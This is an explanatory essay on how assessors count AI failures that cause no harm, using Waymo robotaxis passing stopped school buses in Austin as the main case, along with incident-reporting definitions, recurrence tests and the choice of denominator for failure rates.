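# Counting risk without harm in assessments of deployed AI systems

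## What a failure without harm is and why anyone counts it

A failure without harm happens when an AI system does something wrong that raises the probability of damage, but no damage follows. A driverless car that runs a red light at an empty crossing has failed in this way. So has a lending system that approves an application it should have refused, if a clerk catches the mistake before the lender pays out any money. Regulators and safety engineers count such events because otherwise they could judge a system only by the injuries and financial losses it has already caused, but they disagree, often sharply, about what the counts mean.

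### The Austin school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. By 20 November 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo robotaxis since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to the company's lawyers (Austin ISD, 2025). None of them caused a collision or a reported injury. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

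The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator, had already opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car there had stopped for a bus and then driven around the front of it, close to the children getting off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for the investigation lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. But the investigators thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

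Waymo traced the behavior to a software change and described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, a car waiting at a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the path. Waymo sent a fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company reported no collisions from driving past a stopped bus, and based the recall only on the possibility that doing so "may result in an increased risk of collision".

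The passes continued, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That month the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, began its own inquiry.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the board's preliminary account of one pass. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars when they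 need help: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another car followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

The software had handled this case correctly until a human intervened. Changing how the cars yield to buses would not have prevented the mistake, so the single label "passed a stopped school bus" covers failures with at least two different causes.

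The NTSB added another pass, on 25 March, to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether an earlier remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is weaker evidence against the fix than it appears, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the cars had up to a year of driving after it. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if each encounter had become safer. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's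 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB's inquiry was still open at that point.

### The terms

A *hazard* is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm. The August software release was a hazard from the day it reached the road, even if no car had yet encountered a school bus. *Realized harm* is damage that happened, such as an injury, a financial loss or a breached computer system. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB recorded that the student reported minor injuries. The NHTSA file on the collision lists one injury, while the school-bus file listed none.

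A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. Most failures without harm are also near misses, but a near miss can happen without a failure, as when a car brakes in time for a child who runs into the street.

A *safeguard* is anything that can keep a failure from causing harm, such as a human reviewer, a filter or an isolated test environment. Waymo's cars had at least two safeguards on the road, the sensors that detect pedestrians and the remote assistants. On 12 January, remote assistance caused the failure it was meant to prevent.

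*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm to occur. Analysts count it in whatever unit suits the danger, such as miles, conversations, program runs or encounters. Here the natural unit is an encounter between a Waymo car and a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for the number of these encounters for each vehicle, and separately for its crashes, injuries and citations. The failure *rate* is the number of failures divided by the exposure. *Severity* is how bad a harm is, or would be if it occurred.

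### Expected harm

These terms fit together in one line:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × conditional harm probability × severity

The third term, *conditional harm probability*, is the probability that a failure of a given kind leads to harm once it has occurred. Severity here is an average over the harms that could follow, which range from a scraped door to the death of a child.

In an invented example, a fleet meets 20,000 stopped school buses in a year and wrongly passes one in every 1,000, which makes 20 failures. One failure in 200 ends in a collision, so the fleet should expect 0.1 collisions a year. If an average collision does $500,000 worth of damage, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, although the actual harm in most years will be zero.

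*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) derives the same product for a single decision: E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H], where F is a failure, H is harm, S is severity and A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing is lost unless harm occurs, the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. If harm occurs only through a failure, the probability of harm is the probability of failure times the probability of harm given failure. Multiplying by the number of decisions restores the exposure term.

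Splitting the formula this way separates the parts that different people control. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with a made-up lender whose AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that does harm costs $50,000 on average. If the process is almost fully automatic and 85% of the failures cause harm, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch all but 15%, it falls to $225,000. The system makes 30 mistakes a month either way, so someone who looked only at the losses might wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

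Some assumptions in Srivastava and Sah's framework don't fit the school bus cases well. They treat the failure probability as independent of how much automation the deployer chooses, but admit this may not hold, since heavy automation may affect how carefully a firm tests. They also show that the conditional harm probability equals the probability that a faulty output gets carried out, provided that carrying it out always does harm. That simplification is reasonable for a bad trade but not for driving, since the cars carried out every one of the Austin passes and hurt nobody. For driving, the third term also has to cover whether a child was there, and whether the car would have seen the child and stopped. Srivastava and Sah leave testing the framework against real data to later work.

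### Why count failures that hurt no one

Severe harm is usually too rare to reveal a rising failure rate in time. If the invented fleet's failure rate doubled, its expected collisions would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, but the chance of a year without a collision would fall only from about 90% to about 82%. An analyst who watched only collisions would most likely see none before or after the change. Wrongful passes would rise from about 20 to about 40. Something similar happened at Waymo, where engineers had no crash to investigate. According to the recall report, they found the fault in October 2025 while analyzing an increase in the rate at which cars passed buses with their stop arms out.

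The other reason to count failures without harm is that luck can decide whether a failure hurts anyone. The car that drove past a school bus with a student still in the road behaved much like the cars that drove past when the road was clear. The difference was a few seconds, which the software did not control, so grading the drives by their outcomes would measure the children's timing. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes a practical version of this argument in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, holding that regulators should not have to wait for a robotaxi to kill a child before they act on a documented pattern of dangerous driving.

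How much of it was luck is open to dispute, though. Waymo stressed in the recall report that the sensors built to detect pedestrians stayed fully functional during the passes. If those sensors would have stopped the car for any child in its path, a safeguard kept the students safe and the conditional harm probability was low. If not, the students were lucky. Two dozen passes without a collision are too few to tell which is true, because even if one pass in 50 led to a collision, there would be none in 24 passes about 60% of the time.

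### The case against the counts

Critics of counting failures without harm have good arguments, and the school-bus case supports many of them. One is that a count depends on who is looking. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, while reports from Atlanta depend, as Koopman notes, on somebody seeing a robotaxi commit a violation. Austin documented 19 violations and Atlanta six, but those figures don't show which city's children were in more danger.

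The total also depends on how incidents are defined. NHTSA's request to Waymo covered cars that passed a bus just beginning to extend its stop arm, as well as clearer violations, and told the company to count multiple reports of the same incident separately. The school district counted passes recorded on video. In its recall report, Waymo counted 12 citations that it tied to the software fault. All of these counts can be accurate, but quoting only the largest or smallest can make the problem look bigger or smaller than it is.

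Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires knowing how many stopped school buses each group met, and that figure is missing. Austin's school district estimates that drivers of all kinds illegally pass its buses a little over 7,000 times a year. That is far more than Waymo's 24, but robotaxis make up a small part of the city's traffic. Koopman's rough calculation puts Waymo at perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at this task. Waymo said that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

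It is easy to resort to guessing the later terms of the formula. Srivastava and Sah unintentionally show this when they apply their framework to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure would do harm, then divide the $440 million by the product of the two to get a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment. But the $440 million is the loss from a single failed deployment, and the formula requires an average over all the firm's deployments, including the ones that went fine. The estimate is given to two decimal places with almost no evidence to support it.

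A reader of Koopman's post raised a broader objection. The reader supported the NTSB investigation but asked whether cars that are much safer overall, and worse in a few rare situations, might be a worthwhile trade. Waymo's chief safety officer argued similarly, citing far fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers have. They are partly right, because expected harm is a sum over every kind of failure, and failures around school buses are only one kind. But Koopman observed that if the bus problem was new in the autumn of 2025, then the millions of safe miles before it were driven by different software and had not predicted how the new version would behave around buses. Waymo stated in its recall report that the problem was new.

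Nobody observes all four terms directly, so analysts use three kinds of evidence. Exposure-based rates, such as failures per mile or per encounter, supply the first two terms, exposure and failure rate. Counterfactual harm estimates compare what a system did with what would have happened under a stated alternative, which helps analysts estimate conditional harm probability and severity. Records of humans taking over, such as the logs of test drivers who switch off automated driving, help analysts estimate the failure rate and, because the human is a safeguard, how often a failure causes harm.

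## Deciding which harmless failures to record

Assessors have to decide which harmless failures to record before they can count them. A low threshold brings in early warnings along with a lot of noise, while a high one keeps the file small but may leave little in it except accidents that everyone already knew about. Several organizations have set different thresholds for AI systems, so a car that runs a red light can count as a near miss for one organization but not for another.

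### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to an accident into four stages. A *hazard*, in their narrow sense, is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm, such as a dangerous capability that testers find in a model before its release. A *situation* is a hazard in a setting where it could do damage, as when the developer releases that model to the public. In their example of a *near miss*, a model makes a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. In a *harm event*, the damage occurs, as when attackers use a cyberweapon that a model produced.

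Wei and Heim group hazards and situations as "issues", and near misses and harm events as "incidents", because people find the two groups in different ways. A hazard has not affected anyone yet, so someone has to look for it, for instance by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Incidents have effects that users, employees or bystanders may notice. A reporting form for the general public will therefore collect few hazards, even if it is well worded.

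The definition of a near miss is unclear when a system's own safeguard prevents the harm. Wei and Heim write that in a near miss, harm generally doesn't occur because of "circumstances beyond the system's control". That fits the deepfake, which other companies removed, but it fits less well when a car's own emergency braking prevents a collision. Whoever keeps the records has to decide whether a built-in safeguard is part of the system.

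### Where the definitions disagree

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out two main categories. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. These harms are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights, and damage to the environment, to communities or to property. The definition of an *AI hazard* is the same except that no harm has to follow: it is enough that the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses and dangerous conditions in which nothing has happened yet.

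The OECD's main distinction, between AI incidents and hazards, depends on whether harm occurred, however minor. The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers news reports of both. One entry, OECD's *Waymo Recalls Over 1,200 Robotaxis After AI Glitch Causes Collisions* (2025), treats collisions with gates and chains as harm, although nobody was seriously hurt. Another, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), describes a robotaxi that narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. Under the written definitions, nearly hitting the toddler is only a hazard, while hitting a gate is an incident. The OECD partly makes up for this with a category of *serious* hazards, which could plausibly lead to a death or a comparable disaster.

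The AI Incident Database is a public catalog that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, mostly from news reports. Its editors count near misses as incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an *incident* as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". An *issue* is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. One of their examples is a news story about researchers who fooled image-recognition software by altering a stop sign, which was not an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness. A *variant* is an incident that has the same causes and AI systems as one already in the database, and similar harms.

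The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has classified the same kind of event in two ways. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates *harm events*, where harm definitely occurred, from *harm issues*, where it reasonably could have. Near misses are the issues in which harm was imminent and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented it. By this definition, a self-driving car that runs a red light is a near miss if a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, but only an issue if the junction is empty. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), however, gives a car that misses a stop sign at an empty junction as its example of a near miss.

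Applying all five sets of definitions to the same three events gives the following labels.

| Definitions | A pedestrian jumps clear of a car running a red light | A car runs a red light at an empty junction | An altered stop sign fools software in a research test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda, for the OECD | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard |
| McGregor and colleagues, for the AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident if someone alleges near harm, otherwise issue | Issue |
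| Hoffmann and Frase, for CSET | Near miss | Issue | Issue |
| Dixon and Frase, for CSET | Near miss | Near miss | Hazard |
| Wei and Heim | Near miss | Near miss | Hazard |

Failures with nobody nearby, such as running a red light at an empty junction, are the hardest to classify and also the most common. Suppose a fleet of cars runs 100 red lights in a year. In 96 cases nobody is nearby, in three a pedestrian jumps clear, and in one the car hits somebody. The OECD's definitions count one incident and 99 hazards. CSET's 2023 definitions count three near misses, while its 2025 definitions count 99. Anyone who compared the two CSET totals without reading the definitions would conclude that the cars had become far more dangerous.

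Safeguards cause a similar disagreement. If a clerk who checks every loan stops a mistaken approval, Dixon and Frase would call it a near miss because someone intercepted the harm. Hoffmann and Frase reserve the term for luck and *atypical* interventions, and a routine check is neither. Their definition usefully limits near misses to cases where the normal defenses failed, but a lender who recorded only those cases would never learn how many mistaken approvals the clerk stopped.

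### The recurrence test

Regulators of medical devices avoid much of this argument by asking manufacturers what would be likely to happen if a malfunction recurred. Under the US rule, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a malfunction if a repeat of it, in the same device or a similar one that the company sells, would be "likely to cause or contribute to" someone's death or serious injury. This applies even if the malfunction hurt nobody. A separate clause covers devices that may already have contributed to a death or serious injury. The quoted wording comes from eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The statute behind the rule, which appears in OpenJurist's *21 USC 360i*, uses the same test.

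Asking whether a failure would be dangerous if it happened again is a better test for recording harmless failures than judging whether harm nearly happened. A car that ran a red light at an empty junction had the same fault as one that ran a red light and narrowly missed a pedestrian. A repeat of either would be equally dangerous, so both are recorded. The test also leaves out failures that could never do much damage. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish soccer club's AI camera that kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and filmed the referee instead of the match. That error could recur every week without killing anyone. The rule also covers similar devices, so a manufacturer cannot treat a fault as confined to the unit where it appeared. This suits software that runs identically in thousands of cars.

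The test requires a forecast, and "likely" is ambiguous. If it means more likely than not, a driving error that ends in a collision once in 200 times would never qualify. ComplianceOnline, a vendor of compliance training, uses a much lower threshold, under which a malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a repeat is "not remote". The OECD's "could plausibly lead to" is lower still, since people can imagine how almost any software fault might lead to an injury.

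AI systems also repeat their mistakes far more often than most medical devices do. Suppose that an error in a chatbot's medical advice causes a serious injury once in every 100,000 times. A single repeat is unlikely to injure anyone, but if the chatbot makes the error 10 million times a year, it will cause about 100 serious injuries. Anyone applying the test to an AI system should therefore consider all the repeats expected over a stated period, such as a year, and not just the next one. They should also imagine the repeats under ordinary conditions, with normal traffic at the junction, because an exact replay of a harmless event would also be harmless.

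Another weakness is that manufacturers judge their own malfunctions. Wei and Heim recount how car manufacturers, facing unclear disclosure requirements, told US investigators that problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the investigators had identified. A company that applies the recurrence test should write down its reasoning, including for failures it decides not to report, so that others can check it later.

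### What a record should contain

Dixon and Frase propose a long report template that covers the type of harm, its causes and severity, the system's technical details, the people affected and the response. It also has fields for existing safeguards, how often the problem occurs and the size of the exposed population. But a near miss gets the same label whether a safeguard or chance prevented the harm, and there is no field for the number of times the system could have failed. For failures without harm, these gaps matter more than most of what the template includes.

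A shorter record can fill them. The one below is for an invented lender.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What failed | Version 4 of the lending system matched a payslip to the wrong applicant and approved a $40,000 loan |
| What stopped it | A clerk compared the names before the lender paid out |
| Design or luck | Both: the check is part of the process, but clerks check only one approval in ten, chosen at random |
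| How the lender found it | The routine check, with no complaint and no loss |
| Exposure | 1,000 approvals by version 4 since its release, of which clerks checked 100 |

Without the third line, the second would be too reassuring. A safeguard did stop the loan, but it would have missed the mistake nine times out of ten. The last two lines show that the clerks found this one mistake by checking only 100 of the 1,000 approvals. If they catch every mistake in the approvals they check, the best estimate is about ten mistaken approvals, nine of which went through. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, since they found only one, but "one error, caught in time" would still have been a badly misleading summary.

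Recording how each failure was found also helps prevent readers from seeing a false trend. If the lender doubled its checks next month, it would probably find about twice as many mistakes even if the system hadn't changed. The record should also name the software version, because an update can introduce or remove a fault.

### How recording goes wrong

A threshold that is too low can overwhelm reviewers, as Wei and Heim warn, and the figures they collect suggest that the workload from a given threshold is hard to predict. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, or between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one. Another healthcare estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what people thought worth reporting. A reviewer who planned for the lower figure and got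 the higher one would have more than 60 times as many harmless cases as expected.

Two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its review queue had a backlog of reports that didn't meet its definition of an incident, according to McGregor and colleagues, so the editors created a category called "issues" to hold them. A company could similarly log every known failure in a few fields and send only those that pass the recurrence test to a human investigator. Grouping repeats of the same fault as variants saves further work, as long as the log counts the repeats.

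Public databases often don't show how many separate failures occurred. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that one entry in the AI Incident Database can cover several instances of harm, because the editors sometimes follow news stories that group related events. For example, the 19 passes of school buses in Austin share one entry, Incident 1300. Dividing the number of entries by miles driven would count all 19 as one failure. The database also depends on journalists, so it overrepresents failures that make good stories.

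Labels are unreliable even when trained people apply them. CSET's annotators used an early set of categories to classify 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown, according to a summary on the database's site. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed most about intangible harm, such as distress. This disagreement can affect whether an event counts as a hazard or an incident under the OECD's definitions, which treat psychological harm as harm to health. When the pedestrian jumps clear of the car, the event is an incident if the pedestrian is traumatized but only a hazard if they are annoyed. Similarly, the AI Incident Database's *Texas school children* page lists the school bus passes under the heading "Incidents Harmed By", although no child had a reported injury.

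Clearer definitions would help, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable. When it is unclear whether design or luck prevented harm, recording "unknown" is better than guessing, because a later investigator can fill in the answer but may never think to question a confident entry.

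Failures that people fix without telling anyone do the most damage to a record. A clerk corrects a loan, or a user sees a wrong answer and asks again. Even people who do complain tend to go to whoever is closest. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

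Unrecorded corrections bias the log as well as shrinking it, because they leave out the cases in which a safeguard worked. Suppose a lending system makes 30 mistakes a month, and clerks fix 25 of them without recording them. The log shows five failures, all harmful, so the probability that a failure causes harm appears to be 100% when it is about 17%. The lender could prevent this by having the button that cancels an approval also save a copy of the case.

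## Choosing the denominator and computing a rate

An assessor needs a rate of failures per unit of exposure to tell whether an AI system is becoming more dangerous. Even a complete count of failures is not enough, because it can double without the system getting worse. Exposure is usually harder to count than failures, and two reasonable ways of counting it can lead to opposite conclusions.

### What a raw count mixes together

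The number of failures in a record depends on how much people use the system, how often it fails per use, and what share of those failures people report.

recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × share reported

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month and fails in one of every 1,000, and users report 1% of the failures. The log contains 10 reports for the month. A year later the chatbot has three million conversations a month and fails in one of every 2,000, but press coverage has raised the share of failures reported to 4%. The log now contains 60 reports for the month. The count has grown sixfold, although the failure rate has halved.

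Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. For example, almost all of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but they don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions it affects, so nobody can turn the known cases of discrimination into a rate.

Driverless cars make a good test of how far counts mislead, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and their yearly mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news. They used each source separately to sort 85 months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The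 two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The method made some of this disagreement unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, so the method assigned them to the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The state recorded collisions every month, so its data could not match in those 46. In the other 39 months the phases agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. That is better than the kappa suggests but still poor. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different cars, since the database includes Teslas that had a human supervising.

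Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by California's miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly count was flat while incidents per million miles fell, and they concluded that growth in driving had kept the count from falling. They may be right, but if the underlying rate had never changed, a trend at least that steep would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274).

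### Building the denominator into the question

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose SORT, a method in which an assessor must choose a denominator before counting anything. SORT stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, and every question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the Austin school buses, the question might be "Among Waymo cars that meet a stopped school bus, how many drive past it per school term?" They designed SORT with realized harm in mind, but the risk event can also be a failure without harm, as in this example.

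The assessor then estimates harm and exposure in two consecutive periods and grades the evidence for each in one of four tiers:

- Tier 1 is a direct reading from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey of how many people scammers have contacted.
- Tier 3 is a range that experts consider plausible.
- Tier 4 is a refusal to estimate, for cases where the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

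The weaker grade applies to the result as a whole. The two trends together put it into one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Total harm can still grow when the result is "mitigating" if use grows faster than the system improves. To avoid false precision, the assessor also attaches an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of 2 means the assessor is 95% confident that the true value lies between half the estimate and double it. A computer draws random values from these ranges and records how often each category occurs. If a trend is too flat to show a clear direction, the result is "unclassifiable".

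Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on driverless cars, where the harm data are Tier 1. US regulators recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is much less certain than the crash count, because they estimated it by scaling up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone gives a rate of about 4.4, and the higher share alone gives about 7.5. The rate fell in either case, but the size of the fall depends largely on the mileage estimate.

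The method failed for cyberattacks. In data on large financial firms, 87% of the security incidents recorded in one year were successful breaches, and 96% the next year. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that firms deal with failed attacks privately. If so, failed attacks that did no harm are missing from the data, and no one can calculate from it how often attacks succeed.

### How a chatbot count rose from 2 to 110,025

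In the method's main case study, Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many conversations per year involved a US user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate the number of harms in each. The model found two entries and estimated two harms for 2024, and found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for 2025.

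Six of the 12 entries described individual people, and three described safety tests. The remaining three were composites, which cover a general pattern instead of a single event. Two of these composites produced almost the whole increase. One covered an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A user who shows such signs has only given the chatbot an opportunity to respond badly, so these users belong in the denominator of a harm rate and should not be counted as harms.

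The result from the OECD's monitor was very different. After removing composites and duplicates from its entries, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one harm in 2024 and four in 2025.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the original figures, estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Mengesha and colleagues use a figure of roughly 850 million weekly users for December 2025, and 0.15% of that is about 1.3 million people a week.

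OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the numbers a lot. About five in every 10,000 messages would contain these signs. A detector that caught all five but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others would flag about five more, doubling the apparent prevalence.

Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% figure to all US chatbot users and estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% after that. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7 while relevant conversations grew by a factor of 3, so they classified the trend as mitigating. The simulation gave that category a weight of 59%, against 32% for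 unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

The totals are probably much too high, because the assumed failure shares come from tests that OpenAI filled with conversations likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The case study also doesn't independently confirm that the models improved. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed failure share, so dividing harm by exposure only gives back that share. The improvement they found is therefore OpenAI's own finding that its newer models do better on its tests. It may well be true, since OpenAI also estimated a 65% drop in unsatisfactory responses in real use.

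### School buses per mile, per car and per encounter

Santoro describes driverless cars as the one AI field that largely avoids the denominator problem, because companies report their miles. Miles work as a denominator for crashes but are a poor one for failures that can happen only in special situations.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing about 1.5 school buses a week in Austin and driving about two million miles a week across the country. The rate for Austin should use only the miles driven there. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026. If it had the same share that autumn, the rate there was about 10 passes per million miles. Dividing Austin's passes by the national mileage gives less than one per million miles, which wrongly makes the rate look negligible.

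Human drivers may do no better by this measure. Surveys cited by Education Week (2026) estimate that they illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year in the United States. They drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which makes the rate about 13 illegal passes per million miles.

Counting by vehicle reverses the result. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman divides 24 violations by a fleet of 200 cars to get 12%, and estimates the figure for human drivers in Austin at about 1%. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports a far larger gap, dividing 25 violations by about 100 robotaxis to get one violation for every four cars, compared with one for every 263 other vehicles in the area.

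| Denominator | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | About 10 per million (Austin) | About 13 per million (national) | Slightly better |
| Vehicles, Koopman's figures | 12 per 100 | About 1 per 100 | 12 times worse |
| Vehicles, School Transportation News' figures | 1 per 4 | 1 per 263 | 65 times worse |
| Encounters with a stopped bus | Perhaps 1 per 100 to 1 per 500 | Unknown | Unknown |

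A rate per vehicle is unfair to robotaxis, which work for much of the day while most private cars sit parked. A rate per mile favors human drivers, since many of their miles are on highways, where school buses don't stop. Counting by encounter with a stopped bus would avoid both problems, but the public data are thin. Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide. If that means 2,000 to 9,000, and Austin had 8% of them, the cars there illegally passed between one in 100 and one in 500 of the stopped buses they met. A commuter with that record who met a stopped bus every school morning would break the law between twice a year and once every three years. That looks much more serious than 10 per million miles, even though both figures describe the same events.

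No comparable figure exists for human drivers. The NTSB account of 12 January, in which six vehicles passed one bus, can't be used to calculate one. Investigators studied that bus because a robotaxi had passed it, and the number of drivers who waited isn't known.

Hospitals face a similar choice. Santoro suggests three denominators for harm to patients: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that a system informs, and every patient encounter in which a system is active. Suppose a hospital records 10 harmful errors among a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 encounters. The rate is one in 100,000, one in 5,000 or one in 1,000, depending on the denominator. A vendor would prefer to quote the first, which is the lowest. Counting decisions is the most useful for judging safety because it leaves out the many outputs that nobody acts on, but most hospital record systems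 don't yet log those decisions.

The best denominator is usually the number of situations in which the failure can occur, counted over the same place, period and software version as the failures. This applies both to disengagements, which companies usually report per mile, and to failures of frontier models, which an assessor might count per run.

### Waymo's crashes against the human baseline

Crashes can happen almost anywhere, so miles are a better denominator for them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page. They had 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with a human baseline of 0.21. Human drivers would have had about 57 such crashes over the same distance (271.3 × 0.21). Waymo's published reduction of 95% implies that its cars had three, two in San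 Francisco and one in Phoenix. For crashes with any reported injury, the rate was 0.67 per million miles for Waymo's cars and 3.77 for human drivers, which works out to about 182 crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo makes several adjustments to the baseline:

- It uses police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, and leaves out freeways.
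- It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense areas where people crash more often.
- It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries.
- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Two human-driven cars that hit each other count as two, because each of their drivers had a crash. National figures for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

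Critics can object to most of these choices, but few of the objections would change the result much. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury baseline would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The age of the cars also explains very little of the difference. The average human drives an older car than Waymo does, but an insurance study that Waymo cites found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent models, compared with 92% fewer than for all cars.

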